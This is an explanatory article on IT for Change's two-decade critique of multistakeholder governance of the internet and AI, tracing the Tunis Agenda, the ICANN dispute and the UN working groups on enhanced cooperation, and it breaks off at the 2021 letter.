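# IT for Change's critique of multistakeholderism in internet and AI governance

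## What is multistakeholder governance, and how did IT for Change come to oppose it?

IT for Change is a non-governmental organisation in Bengaluru, India, that works on digital technology and social justice. For about two decades it has criticised multistakeholder governance, in which governments, companies, civil society groups and technical experts deliberate or decide together. Its criticism first concerned internet governance and more recently has extended to artificial intelligence. Its main objection is that giving companies equal standing with governments shifts the power to make public policy to the companies. It would prefer governments to decide, as equals, after hearing from everyone else. The dispute goes back to a UN summit that ended in 2005 with a compromise, which the two sides still interpret differently.

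### Two ways of making international rules

The management of web addresses is an everyday example of multistakeholder governance. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private not-for-profit body in Los Angeles, sets the rules on which endings an address may carry (.com, .org and so on). Kruger (2016), in *Internet Governance and the Domain Name System*, a briefing for the US Congress, described how committees open to the internet's various constituencies work towards consensus from the bottom up, and an international board takes the final decision. The board must consider advice from a committee of governments, but it can reject even unanimous advice if 60 per cent of its members vote to do so.

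The general principles for international telephone calls are instead set out in a treaty, the International Telecommunication Regulations. Governments negotiate it at conferences of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications. A telephone company can lobby its government or send someone with the national delegation, but only states can adopt the text. This is multilateral governance, in which governments decide and each has equal formal standing.

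Scholars have found multilateral governance much easier to define than multistakeholder governance. Raymond and DeNardis (2015), in *Multistakeholderism*, started from an older definition of multilateralism, "coordinating national policies in groups of three or more states", and looked for an equivalent for multistakeholderism. On their account, multistakeholder governance needs at least two of four classes of participant (states, intergovernmental organisations, firms and civil society), an issue that the participants regard as public, and procedural rules that spread authority among them. The four classes alone allow eleven combinations, and the rules can rank the participants differently in each. Raymond and DeNardis did not dismiss the term as a buzzword, but they warned that people can use so loose a concept to conceal or advance particular interests. They also found that internet governance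 often falls short of its multistakeholder rhetoric. Their work gives some independent support to IT for Change's suspicion of the label, but not to its preference for governments.

Raymond and DeNardis use "multistakeholderism" for the arrangements themselves. In the political dispute, the word more often means the view that such arrangements are the right way to govern a field. Critics apply it specifically to extending these arrangements from consultation to decision-making.

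The case for multistakeholder governance is largely practical. Kruger pointed out that the internet crosses national borders, where each state's authority ends, and that it works only because its mostly private operators choose to cooperate. Lawrence Strickling, the US official then responsible for internet policy, argued in 2011 that multistakeholder processes are faster and more flexible than "traditional top-down regulatory models". These reasons are strong for technical coordination but weaker for privacy, intellectual property or cybersecurity, which states have long handled through legislation and treaties. ICANN's decisions also affect these areas.

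### The quarrel over ICANN

ICANN manages the domain name system, which lets one computer find another from a web address, and coordinates the numerical addresses behind it. The US Department of Commerce created ICANN by agreement in 1998 and kept a veto over the master list of address endings. DW's *EU Pleased With Internet Agreement* (2005) explained that, in theory, this let Washington disconnect the domain of a country it was feuding with. Many other governments thought it wrong for one state to hold that power over a network they all depended on.

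Their objection led to a confrontation at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which met in Geneva in December 2003 and, as ITU's *Outcome Documents* (2006) records, in Tunis from 16 to 18 November 2005. The Geneva meeting reached no decision on ICANN and referred the question for study. The resulting UN working group reported in July 2005 that no single government should have a pre-eminent role. It set out four possible models, three of which would have replaced ICANN or made it answerable to an intergovernmental body. The United States refused to transfer control. The European Union at first supported the American position, but in September it shifted towards favouring a larger international role.

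On 15 November, the day before the Tunis meeting opened, the United States, the EU and more than 100 other countries announced a deal. ICANN and the United States kept their roles. The other governments got a new discussion forum and a promise of closer cooperation on policy. RFE/RL reported that the forum would have no decision-making powers, and delegates admitted to reporters that the deal was vague. "We haven't resolved everything," ITU secretary-general Yoshio Utsumi said in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Tech summit ends with Internet control in question*. But an EU source quoted by DW believed that the Americans were now obliged to negotiate with all states over the longer term.

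The US government's contract with ICANN expired on 30 September 2016. The US had refused to hand its oversight role to a government-led or intergovernmental body, so the role passed to ICANN and its community of stakeholders. This ended the US government's formal privilege without giving other governments the joint authority that many had wanted in 2005.

The end of the contract also left ICANN subject to US and California law, which ICANN itself counts as part of what "jurisdiction" means in this debate. Weeks later, eight Indian civil society organisations issued a joint statement, *Internet's core resources are a global public good* (2016). They thanked the US government for giving up its role in the address list, but argued that the internet's core resources still could not remain under one country's jurisdiction. *ICANN's US jurisdiction*, a mailing-list message that circulated the statement,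 names IT for Change among the issuing organisations.

### Two mandates from one summit

The governments wrote their compromise into WSIS's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005). Paragraph 34 gives a working definition of internet governance, in which governments, the private sector and civil society, "in their respective roles", develop and apply the shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures and programmes that shape how the internet evolves and how people use it. The definition is broad and could cover a technical standard, a company's programme or a treaty on cybercrime.

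Paragraph 35 then assigns the roles. Authority over internet-related public policy is "the sovereign right of States". The private sector has an important role in the internet's development, in "the technical and economic fields", and civil society also has an important role, "especially at community level". Intergovernmental organisations help to coordinate policy, and international organisations contribute to technical standards and relevant policies. Only the item on states mentions authority. The paragraph gives civil society a modest place, so IT for Change has accepted a limit on its own standing, as well as on that of companies, by defending this division.

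The Tunis Agenda sets out two separate mandates. In paragraph 72, governments asked the UN Secretary-General to convene the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), where all groups would discuss public policy. The IGF could make recommendations "where appropriate", but under paragraph 77 it is non-binding and has no oversight function. A decade later, Kruger described the IGF as an annual meeting that produced no negotiated outcomes and made no formal recommendations to the UN.

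The other mandate, in paragraphs 69 to 71, is for "enhanced cooperation", which is meant to enable governments, "on an equal footing", to carry out their roles in international public policy on the internet. It excludes day-to-day technical work unless that work affects such policy. But the process was to produce globally applicable principles on policy for the internet's critical resources, including the addressing system. The Secretary-General was to start the process by the end of March 2006, involving all stakeholders "in their respective roles", and the "relevant organizations" were to report on progress every year. The governments did not say which organisations those were, or whether the work needed a new body.

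"Equal footing" in paragraph 69 means equality among governments, not between companies and states. Governments understandably wanted the phrase after the quarrel over ICANN. Parminder Jeet Singh of IT for Change built his reading on this point. In *Response to the Questionnaire of CSTD's Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation*, written for a UN group where he was a civil society member, Singh (2016) separated the wide field of internet governance in paragraph 34 from the narrower field of public policy in paragraph 69. Everyone has a part in internet governance. Public policy, he argued, is by definition what governments make, although others have important roles in developing it.

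Other passages support the opposite view. In paragraph 37, governments called for a multi-stakeholder approach "as far as possible, at all levels", and in paragraph 52 they urged international organisations to give all stakeholders the opportunity to take part in "policy decision-making". A single sentence in paragraph 29 combines both positions, calling for management that is "multilateral, transparent and democratic" and requiring the full involvement of business and civil society. China, Russia and two Central Asian states used the same three adjectives in a 2011 proposal to the UN General Assembly, and the wording remained unwelcome to the US government.

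The text better supports Singh's position on who holds authority over public policy. Paragraph 35 addresses the question directly, and paragraph 68 refers to policy development "by governments in consultation with all stakeholders". The right to take part in decision-making in paragraph 52 need not be a right to an equal say in the decision. Singh also concludes that enhanced cooperation requires a dedicated UN body, but this is an argument about what would work, not something the text establishes. In paragraph 61, the governments said only that the process "could envisage" a suitable framework or mechanisms "where justified".

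### How IT for Change came into the dispute

IT for Change's founders registered it in 2000 as a not-for-profit society under the law of the Indian state of Karnataka. IT for Change considers most mainstream thinking about technology and development "techno-utopic", market-fundamentalist or both, and says this thinking gives companies an opening to take over social systems. It works on education and gender as much as on internet policy. It has special consultative status with the UN Economic and Social Council, which lets an NGO attend and contribute to UN meetings without a vote. In *Information about the suitability of Parminder Jeet Singh for the role*, a note nominating him for a UN working group, IT for Change says the council granted it this status for its work at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) and afterwards.

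Singh and Anita Gurumurthy have both worked for long periods inside the kind of arrangement that IT for Change criticises. Singh was for years the organisation's main representative in internet governance. He was the first elected co-coordinator of the Internet Governance Caucus, the main global civil society network in the field, and from 2008 he spent three years as a special adviser to the chair of the IGF. IT for Change's *Our Team* page for 2020–21 lists him and Gurumurthy as joint executive directors. He has since left that post, and the World Economic Forum's *Parminder Jeet Singh* profile describes him as a digital society researcher who held it "till recently". Gurumurthy, a founding member, is now the only executive director on the *ITfC Leadership Team* page. She leads IT for Change's research and advocacy on data and AI governance, sits on a UN working group on data governance,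 and served on the high-level committee of NETmundial+10, a multistakeholder conference held in Brazil in 2024.

*The road from WSIS to WSIS+20*, a Bot Populi retrospective written after the UN's 2025 review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), recalls how IT for Change was "propelled into the WSIS process by chance". The organization was curious about a summit-level negotiation and wary of the geopolitics. By the Tunis meeting, it says, it could see a handful of corporations consolidating control over the architecture of digital space, with "crumbs" left for the global South. It says the next decade brought "an uncritical celebration of digital multistakeholderism", in which others often sidelined its demands for scrutiny and "systemic accountability".

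Twenty years of hindsight may have sharpened that memory. "Sidelined" also fits poorly with the nomination note, in which IT for Change credited itself with getting its own wording on enhanced cooperation into a General Assembly resolution, though a nomination is a place to list successes. Both accounts can be true if UN processes considered its proposals while the wider field, including much of civil society, continued to favour the multistakeholder model.

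On its *Internet Governance* page, IT for Change blames both "corporatist and statist powers" for shaping the internet, and calls for more control by ordinary people and communities. It rejects the idea that users already steer the internet through their choices, because users mostly act as consumers, who have very unequal means. It also argues that if the internet is no longer just a technical platform, technical experts are not the best people to make the important decisions about it. Singh argued that governments should make these decisions together and hear from everyone else. Whether that would give ordinary people more control depends a good deal on the governments.

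### Being consulted and having an equal part in the decision

Suppose an international body is drafting a rule on when companies may send personal data across a border. In a consultative arrangement, companies and NGOs see the drafts, submit evidence and speak at the meetings. Governments then decide on the text, and can adopt it even if a company objects. Singh took this model from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. In its committee on digital economy policy, governments make the decisions after extensive discussion with all stakeholders. He wanted the same arrangement at the UN, with every country taking part.

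Under equal decision-making, the same companies and NGOs would have to agree to the rule before it could pass. A firm that the rule would restrain could then block it, and IT for Change objects to giving firms that power. ICANN has a third design, in which governments advise and a private board decides. All three designs involve several kinds of participant, so people can call any of them multistakeholder.

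The problem is milder at the IGF because it makes no decisions, and Singh could call it an important body while opposing equal status for companies in policy-making. According to IT for Change, he said at a UN consultation in Geneva in May 2012 that there was little disagreement that something needed to be done about global internet policy. He said the real disagreement was over the role each group should play in making it, and he asked the participants to discuss that first.

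## Why does IT for Change say that equal seats give companies policy power?

Parminder Jeet Singh based his objection to equal decision-making partly on the wording of the Tunis Agenda, but he also thought that governments and companies could "never" make public policy on an equal footing, whatever a summit might agree. The full argument has four steps. Singh made most of it while at IT for Change, and writers close to the organisation made the rest.

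### The argument in four steps

1. Public policy is the work of bodies that answer to a public. In his December 2016 response to the Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation (WGEC), Singh defined public policies as directions for a whole political community, which its "legitimate political authorities" lay down and may enforce with the power of the state.

2. A company may therefore speak, but it may not decide. Singh wrote that a global digital corporation "certainly cannot have an equal role in policy making on par with governments". Manahan and Kumar (2021), in *The Great Takeover*, a study by a campaign group to which IT for Change belongs, gave the reason most plainly. Companies are accountable only to their shareholders, while elected governments have an obligation to act in the public interest.

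3. Where no public body exists, someone else makes the policy. Singh's first example was the OECD, whose members had written principles for internet policy and said that they meant them to apply globally. His second was US law, which binds the largest digital companies and travels with them into other countries. Trade negotiators were meanwhile settling how data could move across borders, and companies were drafting their own good practice for artificial intelligence.

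4. Calling this arrangement inclusive protects it from challenge. This step comes from a Bot Populi essay on *Our Common Agenda*, the UN Secretary-General's 2021 report. The essayist called the claim of equal footing "persuasive, but false", because putting everyone in the same room hides how much more power some of them have. The Secretary-General had recognised that commercial interests dominate internet governance. He still proposed a multistakeholder process for a new digital compact, and saw no need for new institutions.

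The argument depends on the claim about accountability as well as Singh's definition of public policy. If governments make public policy by definition, a company that writes rules for a billion users is doing something else, and the definition gives no reason to stop it. Accountability does give a reason, because a voter can help remove a government, while a user in Nairobi has no comparable power over a company in California.

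The claim about the policy vacuum is easier to check, and Singh's examples support it. He found it ironic that OECD countries worked on digital policy among themselves, yet were the most active in telling UN meetings that no important international issues needed attention. He asked where a developing country could turn if it was unhappy with how a global company handled data within its borders. It could take technical problems to ICANN and the ITU, but he said it had nowhere to take economic and social ones.

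The essayist objects to the word "stakeholder" because it changes the reason someone gets a say. Citizens have a say because the rules will bind them, whereas stakeholders have one because they have an interest in the subject, and a company's interest may be much larger than a citizen's. On that basis, a company that stands to lose billions looks like an especially strong candidate for a seat, although in a democracy the same fact would be a reason to keep it away from the vote.

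### An illustration: a rule on sharing data

A hypothetical proposal for an international rule would make large ride-hailing platforms share their trip data with city authorities and smaller competitors. The platforms oppose the rule because the data gives them much of their advantage.

The draft goes first to a body in which governments, companies, civil society and engineers form four groups, and all four must agree. Three groups accept it, but the companies can hold it up without voting against it. They can ask for a study of the privacy risks, then for a pilot, and then offer a voluntary code instead. Until everyone agrees, the platforms keep the data to themselves. The other groups also have a veto, but it is of little use to them because they want something to change.

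Suppose the same rule goes to a body in which governments decide after consultation. The companies see the same draft and raise the same worry about privacy, which may be a good one. Governments can amend the text to address it or adopt the rule over the companies' objection, because the companies no longer have a veto of their own.

The platforms may still benefit from delay. Singh expected that treaties negotiated through his proposed UN body would need consensus among all its members. The platforms could then hold up a treaty by persuading just one government, most obviously their own, to withhold its agreement. A majority vote would prevent this, but a government that lost the vote could refuse to join the treaty, and the rule would not apply to companies based there.

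Singh argued that while governments wait, powerful actors shape digital systems to suit themselves, and people then invest so much money and political effort in those systems that they become very hard to correct. This is a good argument for acting early, but it supports his preferred institution only if that institution would act faster than the alternatives, and UN negotiations are often slow.

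### The mapping of 103 initiatives

*The Great Takeover* is the largest body of evidence that IT for Change's allies have produced. The Transnational Institute and Friends of the Earth International commissioned it with the People's Working Group on Multistakeholderism, which includes IT for Change. Manahan and Kumar interviewed Singh and Anita Gurumurthy as experts and thanked both for extensive help with the chapter on the internet.

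The researchers looked for global initiatives formed between 2000 and 2021 in five fields: food and agriculture, health, education, the environment, and internet and data governance. Each initiative had to involve at least two kinds of actor in work of a public nature, and either call itself multistakeholder or be suggested by an informant. Corporate involvement was not a stated criterion, but the researchers started from the hypothesis that corporate dominance was growing. They admitted that they had not actively approached participants in the initiatives. Critics of multistakeholder governance therefore helped choose and interpret the cases.

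Across all 103 initiatives, business made up 33 per cent of the actors that the researchers identified in governing bodies. Academic and research institutions made up 15 per cent and international NGOs 12 per cent. The researchers found only ten organisations or individuals that spoke for affected communities or trade unions. Companies convened or led about three-quarters of the initiatives, more than any other group, and the convenor usually decides who else to invite.

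Twenty-one of the cases concerned the internet and data. They ranged from the Christchurch Call, which deals with terrorist content online, to the Electronic World Trade Platform, which the Chinese company Alibaba started to promote rules for online trade. The researchers' figures for this group are less lopsided than the book's title suggests:

| What the researchers counted | Internet and data initiatives |
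|---|---|
| Business share of 164 influential actors | 28% |
| Academic and research institutions | 20% |
| International NGOs | 15% |
| UN and other intergovernmental bodies | 10% |
| Northern donors and governments | 7% |
| Initiatives with Microsoft in the governing body | 9 of 21 |
| Initiatives in which companies convened, hosted or advised | 14 of 21 |
| Initiatives that companies helped to fund | 10 of 21 |

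Business was the largest single group but well short of a majority. Manahan and Kumar replied that the headcount understates its influence, since several of the influential research centres take money from the same companies or from the US government. That is plausible, although a grant does not prove control. Northern governments were also the largest class of funder, making up almost a quarter of the 73 the researchers listed. Corporations made up 16 per cent and corporate philanthropies 15 per cent. These are shares of the number of funders, not of the money they gave.

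The initiatives' subjects are better evidence for IT for Change's argument. Seven of the 21 dealt with cybersecurity and terrorism, a high priority for Northern governments. Only one, Alibaba's, dealt with trade. The researchers found none on how companies collect users' data and keep it for their own profit. The ride-hailing rule would probably never have reached the agenda of any of these bodies, so nobody would have needed to veto it.

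The study cannot show that companies got the policies they wanted, because Manahan and Kumar did not investigate what the initiatives achieved or how their members reached decisions. They used their own judgement to identify the influential actors, and they did not run the same count on intergovernmental bodies. That comparison matters because the book's editors complained in the foreword of corporate capture at multilateral institutions too, through lobbying, conditional funding and officials who move between public and private jobs. If they are right, companies can gain a good deal of policy power without an equal seat.

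### Who attends the Internet Governance Forum

Tjahja, Shahin and Meyer (2022), who had no part in the campaign, studied IGF attendance using the public lists of people who came in person from 2006 to 2019. Their policy brief for the United Nations University, *Who Do You Think We Are?*, found that about 60 per cent of those at each annual meeting were newcomers. The full study, *Who do you think you are?* (2022), counted 18,968 individuals and 7,326 organisations. Some 10,000 of those individuals came only once.

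*Who do you think you are?*, an earlier conference draft by Tjahja, Meyer and Shahin (2021), broke down attendance by group. Civil society made up about a third, governments nearly a quarter, and the private sector about 12 per cent, or 17 per cent including organisations that also belonged to another group. The researchers had expected to find a closed talking shop for established actors, but did not.

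Most people who returned stayed in the same group. Those who left civil society moved most often to the private sector (67 people), while 56 people moved into civil society from government. Movement between any two groups was roughly equal in both directions. This gives little support to the idea that companies steadily absorb their critics, and 67 people is a small number over fourteen years.

People at the IGF chose their own stakeholder labels, and the labels were unreliable. Tjahja and colleagues found that people from ICANN had registered variously as technical community, private sector and civil society. Those from GIZ, the German development agency, had used five labels, including government and private sector. Giving each group an equal say requires knowing who belongs to which group.

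These figures weaken any claim that companies crowd others out of the IGF, but attendance is a poor measure of influence. Tjahja and colleagues warned against treating it as active participation, and a newcomer in the audience has less effect than a regular who helps to set the programme. Singh accepted equal footing at the IGF because the forum only discusses policy, so its attendance lists cannot show what happens when companies have an equal part in making decisions.

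### Can governments be trusted with the decision?

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, has objected that governments may be unrepresentative or repressive. This objection applies to the first step of the argument. Singh's definition refers to legitimate authorities, but "equal footing" gives every government the same standing, including those that voters cannot remove. Suppose the ride-hailing rule instead required platforms to give journalists' travel records to the police. A company's veto would then protect the public, but only while the company found it worthwhile to use.

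Singh answered that a UN body would not control the internet, any more than the World Health Organization controls national health policy. It would do research, propose norms and help states negotiate treaties. A body with only these powers would be too weak to impose censorship, which limits the harm a group of repressive governments could do through it, but it may also be too weak to restrain a large platform.

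IT for Change's allies have little faith in states either. The Just Net Coalition, an international network to which IT for Change belongs, told the 2014 NETmundial conference in Brazil that large corporations "and certain national governments" were tightening their control of the internet. Manahan and Kumar concluded that internet governance was too important for states or corporations to control alone. In their recommendations, which came from members of the working group, they asked what democratic multilateralism would look like in practice and ruled out the twentieth-century UN system as the answer.

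Mueller's objection therefore refutes the assumption that a government speaks for its people, but it does not show that companies should decide policy. A foreign company has no mandate to represent citizens whose government fails to represent them, and it may well comply with that government to stay in the market. The objection is a better argument for courts, rights and independent civil society groups than for corporate votes.

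### Did open consensus build the internet?

In July 2024, members of the technical community argued in an open letter that engineers had built the internet through open consensus and that governments should not displace a method that worked. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition that includes IT for Change and the Association for Progressive Communications, published a reply.

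Singh distinguished technical work from social and economic policy in 2016. Engineers who want two networks to connect share a goal, and they can test whether a proposal works. No such test can settle how much tax a platform should pay or who should profit from a city's trip data. Success in technical work is therefore weak evidence that the same process would work for policy.

The critics were not asking governments to take over the engineers' work either. Singh attached the Indian organisations' joint statement on ICANN to his response. One of the statement's four options would have put ICANN under international law, without intergovernmental oversight, while "fully preserving current ICANN functions and processes".

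The same statement shows why it is hard to separate technical matters from political ones. ICANN had given the .pharmacy ending to a US pharmaceutical group, which decides who may use it. The signatories reported fears that the group's rules would spread American standards on drug patents and other intellectual property to the rest of the world, which made an apparently technical allocation a question of access to medicines. Singh's reply refutes the argument that the internet's origins justify company votes on public policy, but doesn't settle who should decide when a matter is both technical and political. Engineers have reason to fear that governments would claim too many such cases.

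### Is the fault only bad design?

Jeremy Malcolm, in *Criteria of Meaningful Stakeholder Inclusion in Internet Governance* (2015), made a more sympathetic objection, that if multistakeholder bodies are unfair, the remedy is to set criteria for inclusion and hold the bodies to them. This is worth taking seriously because Raymond and DeNardis compared five cases, three of them from internet governance, and found that they worked in considerably different ways.

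Manahan and Kumar conceded that multistakeholder processes can, under the right conditions, be a model for democratic governance. At the suggestion of Richard Hill, one of their informants, they listed eight conditions for an effective process, including a clearly defined problem, an explicit set of participants and negotiation in good faith. They added that current initiatives rarely meet these conditions.

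Two of the conditions are poorly suited to public regulation. One is that every participant should be equally committed to sharing relevant information, but platforms have good commercial reasons to withhold it. The other is that each participant should have enough power to at least partly subvert an outcome that goes against its interests. That may be sensible when the participants need one another's cooperation, but when the purpose is to restrain one of them, it builds in a veto like the ride-hailing companies'.

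Better criteria could still fix many of the faults IT for Change complains about. They could require convenors to publish their funding and pay for people from poorer countries to attend, and stop them from choosing only friendly NGOs. Malcolm's objection therefore works against a blanket rejection of multistakeholder processes, but not where companies keep an equal share in deciding the rules that will bind them, because fair selection and full disclosure do not remove that conflict of interest.

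Gurumurthy's position allows for this kind of reform. In a 2024 input, she called the principles from the NETmundial+10 conference a useful starting point. That view is compatible with opposing a corporate vote, since principles for a fairer discussion do not have to give every participant a share of the final decision.

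## What did IT for Change seek in the UN forums, and what came of it?

IT for Change wanted the UN to have an agency for digital policy. It made the case to two UN working groups, but neither group agreed on recommendations. By 2021, IT for Change was campaigning against a different kind of body, in which companies and governments would sit as equals.

### The proposed agency

Parminder Jeet Singh set out the plan for the agency in his December 2016 paper for the second working group. Governments would decide policy in the agency on the OECD model, after consulting everyone else. The agency would also do research for developing countries, as the UN's trade and development body does on trade. Singh suggested paying for part of the agency's work out of ICANN's income from domain names, which he saw as a kind of global tax.

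One of the agency's early tasks would be to help negotiate a "Framework Convention on the Internet", loosely modelled on the UN's climate convention. A framework convention sets out general principles and procedures, and states add more specific agreements later. Singh thought a treaty with a fixed list of subjects would soon be out of date. He gave the example of a fear that filled that week's newspapers, that people in one country could use fake news to manipulate an election in another.

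He hoped that OECD countries would find it hard to oppose a model they used themselves. But the OECD's members are mostly rich democracies that already agree on a good deal, so the same procedure might work differently among all UN members.

India had proposed a UN Committee on Internet-related Policies in 2011, with much the same design. At the UN consultation in Geneva in May 2012, Singh called it a good basis for dialogue that could "do with many improvements" (Singh, 2012, *CSTD meeting on enhanced cooperation on public policy issues*). The committee would also have overseen the internet's technical bodies, including ICANN, and this oversight role attracted a lot of opposition. By 2016 Singh wanted to delete it, explaining that many people thought it contradicted the Tunis Agenda's exclusion of day-to-day technical work.

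This was a retreat from IT for Change's earlier position. In IT for Change's answer to the first working group's questionnaire, Singh (2013) put forward the joint position of 43 organisations and networks. Their proposals included a separate board to take over the US government's supervision of ICANN. The board might have had 10 or 15 members, with equal numbers from five world regions. The US gave up that supervision a few weeks before Singh wrote his 2016 paper, so such a board would have had much less to take over. He still wanted the new agency to develop public policy principles for the addressing system.

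In another respect he asked for more than India did. He thought no committee, however well funded, could do all the research developing countries needed.

Some people suggested giving the job to the ITU. Singh was sceptical because the ITU has a technical mandate and is less open to outside groups than he thought social policy required. Others said the IGF was already doing the job, but Singh replied that the forum gives governments no way to make policy together.

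### The first working group, 2013–2014

The UN General Assembly passed a resolution requesting a working group on enhanced cooperation, which the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) convened in 2013. IT for Change described the resolution as a hard-won victory for developing countries and began helping them use it. In April 2013 it wrote a paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries in Geneva. It then drafted model answers to the working group's questionnaire, and the South Centre passed them on to those countries' representatives. IT for Change says it could see the influence of its draft in many of the answers they submitted. No other source confirms this, but the method was consistent with IT for Change's view that civil society should supply arguments and governments should decide.

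The working group was itself a multistakeholder body. Jimson Olufuye, a business member of both working groups, recalled in *The evolving face of “Enhanced Cooperation”. What is next after WGEC2.0?* (The Guardian, Nigeria) that the first included 22 states. Business, civil society, and the academic and technical communities had five members each, and international organisations also took part.

Richard Hill, a former ITU official, described two camps. One held that discussions at the IGF and elsewhere already amounted to enhanced cooperation and should continue. Some in this camp wanted all stakeholders on an equal footing, with no special role for governments, and warned that more intergovernmental control could stifle innovation or free expression. The other held that governments had no effective way to make international policy together. *UN Internet Governance Discussion* (Hill, 2014)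 reported that the recommendations members had drafted by February 2014 did little more than encourage further discussion, with more developing countries taking part. Members still disagreed about whether even that text was final. They arranged another meeting for May, but the group never agreed on a full set of recommendations.

Hill thought the group had skipped the necessary step of asking why problems such as spam and the cost of access in poor countries had gone unsolved for so long. The group worked by consensus, and its members did not agree that existing bodies were failing to solve anything, so they could not discuss the causes.

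Civil society was divided too. Best Bits, a network of civil society organisations, told the working group that enhanced cooperation had "not really got off the ground". Some of its members would accept a UN committee with extensive participation on the OECD model, because they believed governments would settle for nothing less. Others saw too many dangers in a new intergovernmental body and preferred to add something to the IGF. Best Bits therefore shared Singh's diagnosis, but civil society was not united behind his remedy.

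### The second working group, 2016–2018

In December 2015 the General Assembly noted governments' "divergent views" and asked for another working group on enhanced cooperation. David Souter, an internet policy specialist at the London School of Economics, said that enhanced cooperation was a fixation for some people and a distraction for others. Ambassador Benedicto Fonseca Filho of Brazil chaired the new group, which had 22 states and 20 other members. The group met five times between September 2016 and January 2018 and received 37 written answers to its opening questions, according to UN CSTD's *Report of the Chair of the Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (2018).

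The two sides had hardly changed their positions. Digital Watch's *CSTD Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (2017) reported from the third meeting that most developed countries and industry representatives saw no need for a new institution, while many developing countries and some civil society members thought existing bodies were neglecting important issues.

In UN CSTD's *Compilation of contributions received in preparation for the 4th WGEC meeting* (2017), the British government argued against creating a new body. It said it had seen no convincing evidence of internet policy issues that existing bodies could not address. The ITU, UNESCO and others were already working on such issues, it argued, and more meetings would be especially hard for developing countries to follow. Britain instead proposed ten improvements, such as opening existing policy processes to outside comment and helping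 people from poorer countries take part.

The International Chamber of Commerce went further and denied that enhanced cooperation was a mandate, calling it "a method of operation" that was already under way. It also argued that nobody had identified a policy issue unique to the internet, since human rights online, for example, are the same as those offline. It concluded that experts in each field should deal with the internet issues that arise there. Singh had already answered that platforms and big data have common features that a health or transport agency will not see as a whole, which is why most countries have a ministry or department for digital affairs.

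Bill Graham, who had helped lead Canada's delegation in the Tunis Agenda negotiations, wrote in UN CSTD's *Contributions from Observers to the guiding questions* (2017) that the essence of enhanced cooperation was to involve all stakeholders. He said governments had responsibilities for public policy but should carry them out in cooperation with others. His account is good evidence of how Canada understood the agreement, but the working groups existed because other governments understood it differently.

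Britain's point about the burden on poor countries is the strongest of these, though it can also support the case for a single agency. Best Bits had complained in 2013 that a "plethora of overlapping bodies" was already keeping developing countries and civil society out. A single agency would help them if it replaced some of those bodies, but Singh proposed adding it to the existing ones.

Hill, by now a member of the second group and active in the Just Net Coalition, accused the opponents of inconsistency, because many of the states that wanted no new body at the UN were also trying to take internet issues to the World Trade Organization (WTO). One had argued that spam was a trade issue because it reduces consumer confidence. Hill (2018) wrote in *Analysis Of The Working Group On Enhanced Cooperation* that, by this reasoning, almost anything is a trade issue, and the WTO becomes the new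 body that these states said they did not want. They could reply that the WTO already existed, but it would be harder to reconcile their use of it with their demand for open and inclusive discussion, because trade negotiations are neither open nor inclusive.

### The proposal with Saudi Arabia, Russia and Pakistan

In September 2017 the group received a joint proposal from Saudi Arabia, Russia, Pakistan and Singh, who was listed as representing IT for Change and civil society. Russia and Saudi Arabia censor the internet, so the proposal is relevant to the suspicion that IT for Change's position mainly helps repressive states.

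In it, the four mainly asked for a UN body through which governments could carry out their roles in internet policy. The body could be a full organisation, a committee or a standing working group, and it could start small and grow. It would develop norms and policies, and stay close to the IGF but separate from it. Its proposed subjects included freedom of expression, privacy, human rights and "Information Security". The drafters put "Information Security" under content and also listed security under infrastructure. Russia has long used the term "information security" to cover information it considers harmful, as well as attacks on networks.

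The joint proposal differs from Singh's own papers. In 2013 he had wanted the new body to have stakeholder advisory groups, which each constituency would choose through a formal process, and in 2016 he had wanted consultation on the OECD model. The joint proposal includes neither and leaves wide discussion to the IGF and other forums. It quotes the items on states and intergovernmental organisations from the Tunis Agenda's paragraph on roles, but omits those on business and civil society. It also names the ITU as a possible host, although Singh had written that the ITU should stick to technical work.

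None of this shows that Singh wanted more censorship. In 2013 he had written that many governments, perhaps most, were not fully democratic. But the safeguards that set his model apart from ordinary intergovernmental rule-making disappeared once he was drafting with governments. At the 2012 meeting he had stated his "firm belief" that more democracy among states would always help democracy within them. He offered no evidence for this, and the alliance of 2017 gives some reason to doubt it.

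### Why the second group sent no recommendations

By the last meeting, in January 2018, Fonseca had given up trying to resolve the disagreement over a new body. UN CSTD's *Fifth Meeting Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (2018), a transcript of the first day, records his plan to put the recommendations everyone accepted in the report and the disputed proposals in an annex, perhaps with a box of arguments for and against a new institution. Hill and Saudi Arabia were content with boxes. Russia wanted the disagreements in the main text. The British delegate said the group's task was to find consensus, "not an academic essay".

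In the opening summary, Fonseca had offered the recommendations "not only to governments but to all stakeholders", and the US delegate proposed deleting the reference to governments. Singh objected that the sentence had to mention governments because the group's mandate was to advise the General Assembly.

In March 2018, Hill blamed the defenders of existing arrangements for insisting that the working group's report contain only what everyone had agreed (*Comments regarding the Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation (WGEC)*, Hill 2018). He said normal UN practice is to record differing views. The document carries IT for Change's name, but Hill wrote it in a personal capacity. Russia had made a similar point at the meeting, citing the General Assembly's instruction to take account of "diverse views". In the resolution, those words describe how the group should involve stakeholders, not what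 its report should contain. Fonseca pointed out that the earlier decisions in the WSIS process had all been made by consensus.

Hill's other explanation is more persuasive because it does not depend on either side behaving badly. In this account, both sides preferred having no report to giving way on whether it would mention new institutions. Defenders of the existing system did not want them mentioned, and their opponents thought leaving them out would imply that none were needed.

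Olufuye recalled that a compromise he proposed nearly worked. The CSTD would hold a yearly forum where governments would discuss internet policy on an equal footing and make recommendations, with everyone else taking part. Carlos Afonso, a civil society member, supported the idea. Olufuye says many Western countries came to support it too, but a handful of states, including Saudi Arabia, held out for a new institution. Fonseca blames nobody in the official report. If Olufuye is right, the governments asking for change rejected something close to the most modest option in their own proposal, a committee under the CSTD.

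The group decided to submit no recommendations.

### The March 2021 letter

In 2020 the UN Secretary-General proposed a "strategic and empowered" high-level body, with members from all stakeholder groups, to build on the IGF's work. The body would address urgent issues, follow up on the forum's discussions and pass policy recommendations to decision-making bodies.

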